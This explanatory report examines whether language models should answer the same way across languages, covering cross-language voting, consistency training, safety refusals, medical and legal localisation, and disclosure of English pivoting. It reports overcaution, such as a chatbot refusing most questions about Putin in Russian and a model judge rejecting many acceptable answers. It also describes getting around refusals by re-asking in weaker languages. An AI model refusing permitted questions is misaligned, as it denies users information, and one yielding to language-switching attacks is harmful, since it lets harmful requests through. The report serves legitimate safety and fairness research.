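The usual argument for voting, that the majority is more often right, doesn't apply to moral questions with no agreed answer. The result then depends on who chose the languages and how the votes are counted. There may also be no majority, as when Llama 3.1 70B's answers on work and leisure split three ways between languages.

Suppose a woman asks whether it is wrong to take a job abroad when her widowed father wants her to stay. A service asks a model ten times in each of five languages, with these invented results:

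| Language | Answers that call it wrong | Majority in that language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 of 10 | Not wrong |
| Spanish | 2 of 10 | Not wrong |
| Arabic | 6 of 10 | Wrong |
| Chinese | 6 of 10 | Wrong |
| Hindi | 6 of 10 | Wrong |

The same 50 answers support either verdict:

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One vote per language | Wrong, by 3 to 2 |
| Average of all answers | Not wrong (42% call it wrong) |
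| Three votes for English, one for each other language | Not wrong, by 4 to 3 |
| One vote per language, with German (2 of 10) in place of Hindi | Not wrong, by 3 to 2 |

Averaging accounts for the model being nearly undecided in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, which a count of languages ignores. But it also lets one language with extreme answers outweigh several with moderate ones. A service could justify giving English extra weight because models' English verdicts came closest to human judgements on UniMoral, but adding weight brings the vote closer to an English pivot. With equal weights, a Hindi vote counts as much as any other even though it may reflect a misread question rather than a moral view.

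Voting can also make verdicts less consistent than routing through English alone. If the rates in the table are the model's true rates and the service takes only one answer per language, the majority verdict on the move will be "wrong" 34% of the time. Two users with the same question will then get different verdicts 45% of the time, compared with 18% if each gets a single English answer. Taking many more answers per language would make the vote stable, but would also change the usual verdict from "not wrong" to "wrong".

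The service could tell the woman that the model's answers were divided and give the main reasons on each side, instead of choosing a verdict. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) has a method for collecting those reasons. It writes a prompt in several languages with matching cultural cues, translates the replies into English and combines them without a vote. The service should probably leave out the names of the languages, because "wrong in Arabic" sounds like a report of Arab opinion, and models' Arabic answers often match American opinion better than Egyptian.

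*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when to report disagreement. It separates issues with an established legal, scientific or ethical norm from issues where views legitimately differ. An answer must uphold the norm if there is one, but on issues where views differ it is marked down for leaving out important perspectives or promoting only one. By that standard, a majority verdict alone would be a poor answer to the woman's question. The paper also uses voting in a more limited way. When at least four of five models objected to an answer that human reviewers had passed, the reviewers looked at it again, but the vote did not decide the result.

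### Training languages to agree

A developer can also train the model so that its languages agree before anyone asks a question. In June 2026, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this without telling the model which answers were correct. The model translated 1,000 English maths questions into other languages and solved each version 32 times. Each solution with final answer *y* then earned the reward

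*R* = log *q*(*y*)

Here *q*(*y*) is the share of solutions with that answer in a target group. The researchers compared three targets: solutions in the same language, solutions in English, and solutions in all *L* languages combined. If *p*ₖ(*y*) is the share in language *k*, the combined target is

*q*(*y*) = (*p*₁(*y*) + … + *p*_L(*y*)) / *L*

Suppose answer A appears in 90% of English solutions, 60% of Spanish ones and 30% of Swahili ones, and answer B in the rest. A Swahili solution would earn these rewards, where a number closer to zero is better:

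| Target | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| English | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| All three combined | −0.51 | −0.92 |

Training the Swahili version towards its own language would make it more likely to answer B. Training it towards either of the other targets would move it to A, and the English target would have the stronger effect.

The results for Qwen 2.5 show the average percentage of correct answers across 11 languages:

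| Model size | Before training | Own language | English | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.1 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 44.2 | 48.8 | 61.0 | 59.6 |

Using English as the training target builds the pivot into training, and it worked about as well as using a target that combines all the languages. Elhady and colleagues still prefer the combined target because it doesn't depend on English being the strongest language.

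The training also did much better than having the model translate questions into English before answering, which raised the 7B model's average only to 46.4%. But the model solved 78.6% of the original English problems and only 50.3% of those it had translated from Spanish, so a better translator could have recovered much of the difference. The model's scores before training also look low. When Lai and colleagues gave the same model the same test with a few worked examples in the prompt, it averaged about 65% with no extra training. A better prompt might therefore have produced some of the same improvement.

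The reward needs no correct answers, so a developer could apply the same method to moral dilemmas, though Elhady and colleagues leave tasks without checkable answers to future work. In the example, the combined target favours A by 60% to 40%, and the model earns the most reward in each language by always answering A. Training would therefore likely turn a divided view into a unanimous one, and the user would have no sign that the model had been divided.

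Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, combine languages by multiplying their probabilities. For Hindi and English, the target for Hindi is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*_Hindi(*y*) × *p*_English(*y*)^β

with a matching formula for English. The number β sets how far Hindi moves towards English. In the example of the job abroad, the model calls the move wrong 10% of the time in English and 60% in Hindi. With β = 1 in both directions, both languages end up at 14%, although the simple average is 35%, because multiplication favours the language with the more one-sided answers. Raising β for Hindi and lowering it for English leaves English closer to its original answers, so a developer can choose anything from a compromise between languages to something close to an English pivot. On general-knowledge questions, the method raised Qwen 2.5 14B's consistency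 score from 68.6 to 79.2, and its accuracy rose both in English and in other languages.

### Training for consistent safety

Refusing harmful requests is a better candidate for this kind of training, since developers usually want the same refusals everywhere. *MPO* (2025), which also transfers safety training from a model's dominant language to others, argues that safety rules are universal but that cultural values may need different treatment. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training in English alone isn't enough, even among 12 European languages.

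Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, keep the examples of good and bad replies in English and add translations of the prompts only. For each prompt, they take the model's hidden state at the last token in each of ten languages, convert it to a shorter list of numbers, and scale every list to length 1. They then measure how nearly the ten lists point in the same direction, using their singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how much of the total lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If all ten lists point the same way, σ₁ is √10, or about 3.16, and the rest are zero. If all ten are perpendicular to one another, every singular value is 1. The training minimises

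loss = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + … + exp(σ₁₀/τ))]

where τ controls how sharply the loss separates large singular values from small ones. The loss is lowest when the prompt has the same direction in every language, so what the model learns about refusing it in English should carry over.

The table shows the percentage of safe replies from Qwen 2.5 7B:

| | English | Bengali | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
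|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.3 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 59.6 |
| English safety training | 99.4 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 66.4 |
| With the consistency loss | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 95.9 |

Agreement on individual prompts, averaged over pairs of languages, rose from 0.50 to 0.97, so the improvement appears on individual prompts as well as in the overall averages. On a separate set of harmful prompts in five languages left out of training, including Thai and Korean, the share of successful attacks fell from 8.1% to 0.5%.

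A high safety rate doesn't show that the model still helps with harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. General knowledge scores are a partial check. They didn't change in English, but Qwen's average over several languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma 2's rose. Bu and colleagues found that applying the loss to the last layer made refusals most consistent but hurt performance in other languages more than applying it to middle layers did. They did not measure local knowledge, which other methods of making languages more alike have reduced.

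The method also depends on the quality of the English training. When that training was weaker, responses were less safe in all ten languages. In that respect, the method works like using English as a pivot, since a mistake about what to refuse in English would spread to Swahili and Kurdish.

### What each method costs

| Method | Training | Work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-translation | None | Two translations, one answer |
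| English reasoning | None | One answer |
| Voting across 11 languages | None | Ten translations, at least 11 answers |
| Training for agreement on maths | About 1.6 million generated solutions | One answer |
| Consistency training for safety | About 1.8 million tokens of data | One answer |

Voting takes the most compute. Lai and colleagues found that models generally needed 8 to 16 solutions to beat a single one, so each question takes roughly 8 to 16 times as much. Some languages take more compute than others because the model splits their words into more tokens. In Telugu, the researchers had to cut the worked examples in the prompt from four to two to fit.

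Safety training with the consistency loss used about three times as much data as English safety training alone (0.59 million tokens), but far less than the roughly 15 million tokens MPO needed. After training, the model answers directly in the user's language without extra computation. However, only someone who can change the model's weights can use these methods, and each new model needs its own training and testing. A company that rents a model from another provider can set up pre-translation or voting instead.

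## Should a model give the same answer in every language?

A developer who can make a model answer the same way in every language still has to decide which answers should be the same. People who favour uniform answers and those who favour local ones both have good arguments, and they are often thinking of different questions.

### The case for the same answer

Nobody should be less safe because of the language they write in. Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests far less often in Yoruba than in English, which gives Yoruba speakers less protection without justification. Health advice raises the same concern. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Qwen 3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English, and underestimated the severity of depression.

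Fairness between users matters most when they live under the same rules. Swiss citizens vote on the same laws whatever language they speak, yet some of the models Barmettler tested often changed their answers with the language. A model can't infer how a particular French speaker should vote from the fact that German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss tend to vote differently on welfare, the military and European integration. Access to information can also differ by language. Barmettler cites research in which Google's Bard chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

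Consistency also lets developers apply test results from one language to another. If a model answers 98% of a safety test acceptably in English, and at most 3% of its answers change in substance when the test is in Hindi, at least 95% of the Hindi answers are acceptable, because only changed answers can be new failures. Without such a limit, developers may not even be able to tell from English results whether a safety measure helps or harms in another language. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents in 16 languages, reports that safety interventions can have opposite effects in different languages.

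Finally, if a model is consistent, people have no reason to ask in several languages and pick the answer they like. Anyone with a translation app can repeat a refused request in another language, so a model protects against a determined user only about as well as it does in its weakest language. A bilingual manager who wants to dismiss an employee could also ask in English and Chinese and quote the more convenient verdict. At the flip rate Li and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4, the two verdicts would differ on about one dilemma in six.

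All these arguments depend on the shared answer being good. When Claude reasoned in English in the nuclear-crisis game, it became more consistent across languages because its advice to Japanese users got worse.

### The case for different answers

Some correct answers depend on where the user lives, including many about law and medicine. Bui and colleagues compare guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries rely on much the same research, but their guidelines differ. The American one combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and gender.

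Treating one country's answer as the standard can therefore penalise good advice. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. It lost marks on a widely used medical benchmark because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law.

Conventions also differ, so a remark that is helpfully frank in one language may be rude in another. People disagree about moral questions even after careful thought, and a model that gives everyone the same answer spreads its developer's view across the world. Barmettler compares a model that people consult about politics to an unelected member of a governing coalition.

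However, a majority opinion isn't right just because it is local. If most people in a country think that men make better political leaders, a model should report that accurately when someone asks about public opinion. But that doesn't mean it should discourage a woman there from running for office.

### Does language identify culture?

Adapting answers to the language of the question works only if the language indicates the user's culture. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports surveys of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries, which can be used to test this. The table shows the percentage who called each behaviour morally unacceptable ("morally wrong" in the US version) in three Spanish-speaking countries and four where English is an official or main language.

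| Country | Abortion | Homosexuality | Drinking alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 27 | 7 | 21 |
| Argentina | 53 | 19 | 41 |
| Mexico | 60 | 24 | 39 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| United States | 47 | 39 | 16 |
| India | 67 | 59 | 76 |
| Nigeria | 86 | 96 | 56 |

Spain's views on abortion are much closer to Italy's (28%) than to Mexico's. A model that adapted to "Spanish-speaking culture" would have to choose between Spain's views and Mexico's or give an average that fits neither country.

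Even the country is a poor guide to a person's values. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that 40% of Christians in Spain consider abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 8% of Spaniards with no religion. That gap is wider than the one between Spain and Argentina. The survey also shows that 22% of Spaniards said abortion isn't a moral issue, so a model that calls it morally acceptable or unacceptable disagrees with them.

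Arabic is the main language of 22 countries with over 450 million speakers, according to *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026). The Middle East Institute reports that in the 2021–22 Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, 76% in Algeria agreed that men are better political leaders than women, while majorities in Lebanon and Tunisia disagreed. Opinion also changes over time. The Wilson Center reports that the survey's next wave found less support for gender equality across the region.

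Models don't reproduce these differences well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire about everyday behaviour. None of the four models tested reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in Arabic or English. Across 90 societies, the models estimated differences at less than half their real size. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States.

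A model does not always represent a culture most accurately in that culture's language. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that switching from Spanish to English brought models' answers closer to Latin American norms for expressing emotions.

Migrants and bilingual people show the problem most clearly. Resck and colleagues describe a model that has been told its user is British but still answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They define consistency so that it rules this out. If *u* is what the model knows about the user, *x* is the question and *l* is the language, a consistent model satisfies

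*M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₁) = *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₂)

The answer may change with the user (*u*) but not with the language (*l*) alone. This definition resolves part of the dispute, because a Mexican user and a Spanish user can get different answers as long as each gets the same answer in every language they speak.

Telling a model who the user is does not by itself make it give the same answer in every language. When Resck and colleagues told models the user's nationality, agreement between answers in eight languages, corrected for chance, rose only from 0.31 to 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.58 to 0.62 in Gemma 2 27B. Training the models towards the answer that most languages shared raised these scores to 0.41 and 0.66.

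A user's language and choice of words are still some evidence about them. A car is usually a *coche* in Spain and a *carro* in much of Latin America, as *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) points out. Translating both as "car" removes a clue about the user that is more specific than their language.

### What professionals want from medical answers

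In September 2026, Bui and colleagues published a survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 170 worked in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (NLP, the field that develops language models) and 57 in anthropology. They were asked whether the language of a medical question should affect the answer. They could say no, because answers should rest only on current scientific knowledge, or yes, because language is part of cultural identity and answers should therefore follow the medical practices of the culture that the language belongs to.

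| Profession | Chose the same answer in every language |
|---|---|
| NLP | 61% |
| Medicine | 54% |
| Anthropology | 19% |

The figures are averages of the three countries. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred the same answer in every language, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. The German medical group was the only one of the six medical and NLP groups whose preference differed significantly from an even split. Bui and colleagues conclude that neither field has a consensus. That is fair for medicine, but the NLP researchers leaned towards consistency. Their groups were small in each country, but a majority of about 60% among all 121 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

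The survey did not include patients as a group or any countries outside Europe and North America. Respondents also had to choose between two positions that can be combined. Of the 44 who left a relevant comment, 13 combined them, saying that the medical content should stay the same but the way a model communicates it may change. Eight others objected that language and culture are not the same thing. Seven worried that adaptation could introduce harmful bias.

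The distinction between content and communication is useful, but it does not settle every case. The two osteoporosis guidelines differ in content, and both are legitimate. Communication can also, in effect, change the advice, as when a doctor softens a warning so much that the patient ignores it.

### Separating shared norms from open questions

The distinction that Chen and colleagues draw between settled norms and open questions comes from X-Value, a benchmark that tests whether models can judge the values in an answer. It contains 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages, on public issues such as migration, religion and bioethics. Two native speakers judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. They worked in three steps:

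1. They decided whether the issue is global or regional, by asking whether it would still matter outside its original culture.
2. They labelled it "consensus" if a settled norm applies within that scope, and "pluralism" if not.
3. They judged the answer by the standard for that label. Besides upholding the norm, an answer on a consensus issue must not excuse misconduct or steer the reader by selecting facts. Besides covering the main perspectives fairly, an answer on a pluralism issue must respect local law and sensitivities.

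They also checked every answer for invented facts, inflammatory examples, insults and dangerous advice. An answer that failed any check counted as inappropriate.

Ten leading models agreed with the human verdicts 69–76% of the time when given only a definition, and 74–83% of the time when given the checks. With the checks, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95% of the inappropriate answers but also rejected 42% of the appropriate ones. Some of its errors and some of GPT-5.4's came from requiring several perspectives on topics where people in the culture broadly agree.

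The second step is the hardest decision. In Pew's survey, 96% of Nigerians called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 5% of Swedes. One reader could label this a global issue on which views differ, another a regional consensus in Nigeria, and a third a human rights issue on which local opinion should not count. These labels would lead to very different advice for a gay man in Lagos. X-Value makes the disagreement explicit, but people still have to decide who chooses the label.

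### Five kinds of question

The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of question.

| Question | What should stay fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| A drug dose | The safe amount for this patient and any dangerous interactions | Brand names, units, local guidelines and the style of explanation |
| A request for dangerous help | The refusal | The explanation and any local service the model suggests |
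| A legal duty | The rule for a given place, whatever language the user writes in | The rule from one place to another |
| A contested moral issue | The facts and a fair account of the main positions | Examples, local law and the considerations this user raises |
| Criticism of someone's work | The faults and how serious they are | Directness, politeness and the order of praise and criticism |

Routing a question about a drug dose through English helps if the model would otherwise misread the question or knows less medicine in the user's language. It does harm if the translator changes a number, a unit or a product name. Some researchers have concluded that people should ask health questions in English, but Bui and colleagues note that those researchers never tested whether the English answers were more useful to the people asking. A cautious service could calculate the dose with and without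 translation and send the user to a pharmacist if the results differ.

Pivoting through English is most useful for refusing dangerous requests, at least in languages in which the model refuses unreliably. The service should check the original message too, because translation can hide the danger. People don't always agree on which requests are dangerous. Most people would want a model to refuse to help build a bomb in any language, but there is less agreement about whether it should refuse questions about a head of state.

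Legal questions are the weakest case for routing through English. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven models with 60 questions about public rules and services that named no country. The models tended to answer questions in Chinese with China's rules and questions in English with US rules. Translating a question about unemployment insurance into English would therefore give a user in China the US rules. A Chinese speaker in Germany would get the wrong country's rules with or without translation. English-speaking countries also have different laws, which is why *Place Matters* (2025) puts the same legal questions to models separately for Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

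The remedy is for the model to ask where the user lives or say which country its answer assumes. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer requests for information, sensibly penalises an answer that presents American institutions as the default, unless it clearly labels the information as specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules.

Routing a contested moral question through English can give everyone the same verdict, but a single verdict may be the wrong kind of answer. A more defensible approach is to use English to collect the main arguments and let the user weigh them. People who believe the question has a right answer will find this evasive. They have a point when the user faces real harm, since a list of perspectives on forced marriage does little to help someone who is about to be made to marry.

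Separating what to say from how to say it works best for criticism. A model could first identify a business plan's faults, in English or any other language, and then phrase them to suit the reader. Translating the request into English first may carry English bluntness into the reply, while a model that answers without translating may soften the judgement itself. A developer could check by asking Hindi and Russian readers whether they would invest after reading the reviews. If their answers differ, the model has changed the content of its review as well as the tone. Anthropic does not yet know how much of this variation in Claude is desirable.

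### Telling users about the pivot

A company that uses pre-translation or English reasoning can tell its users so, but nobody can say how much the latent pivot affected a particular answer.

The main reason for disclosure is that users can't correct a mistake they don't know about. The Chinese user in Piper's example, who would lose a warning about joining a protest, has no reason to suspect that an English answer would differ. But users would soon ignore a standard notice under every reply, and it wouldn't show which answers the pivot had changed. It could also make speakers of smaller languages distrust answers that the pivot had improved.

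A more useful notice would appear when translating through English could affect the result, and would give the user a way to respond. For a legal question, the notice could read, in the user's language, "I worked from an English translation and assumed that you live in Turkey." The service could then offer to change the country or answer without translation. For moderation, the service could tell a user that it blocked a message based on a translation, and let them appeal to someone who reads the original.

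Showing the English reasoning trace is less helpful to someone who can't read English. The service can translate the trace, but the translation may hide the mistake the user needs to find. If an English trace turns the Turkish rumour about the friend's cousin into a fact, the translator has to choose again between the two Turkish past forms. If the translator happens to choose the one for hearsay, the user will think the model understood. A trace in any language may also leave out what led to the answer.

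The English text is still worth keeping, because a bilingual doctor, lawyer or auditor could compare it with the original after a complaint. The user should be able to give them a copy. Users would find it easier to check a short statement of the facts the model relied on, written in their own language and placed before the advice, than a translated trace.
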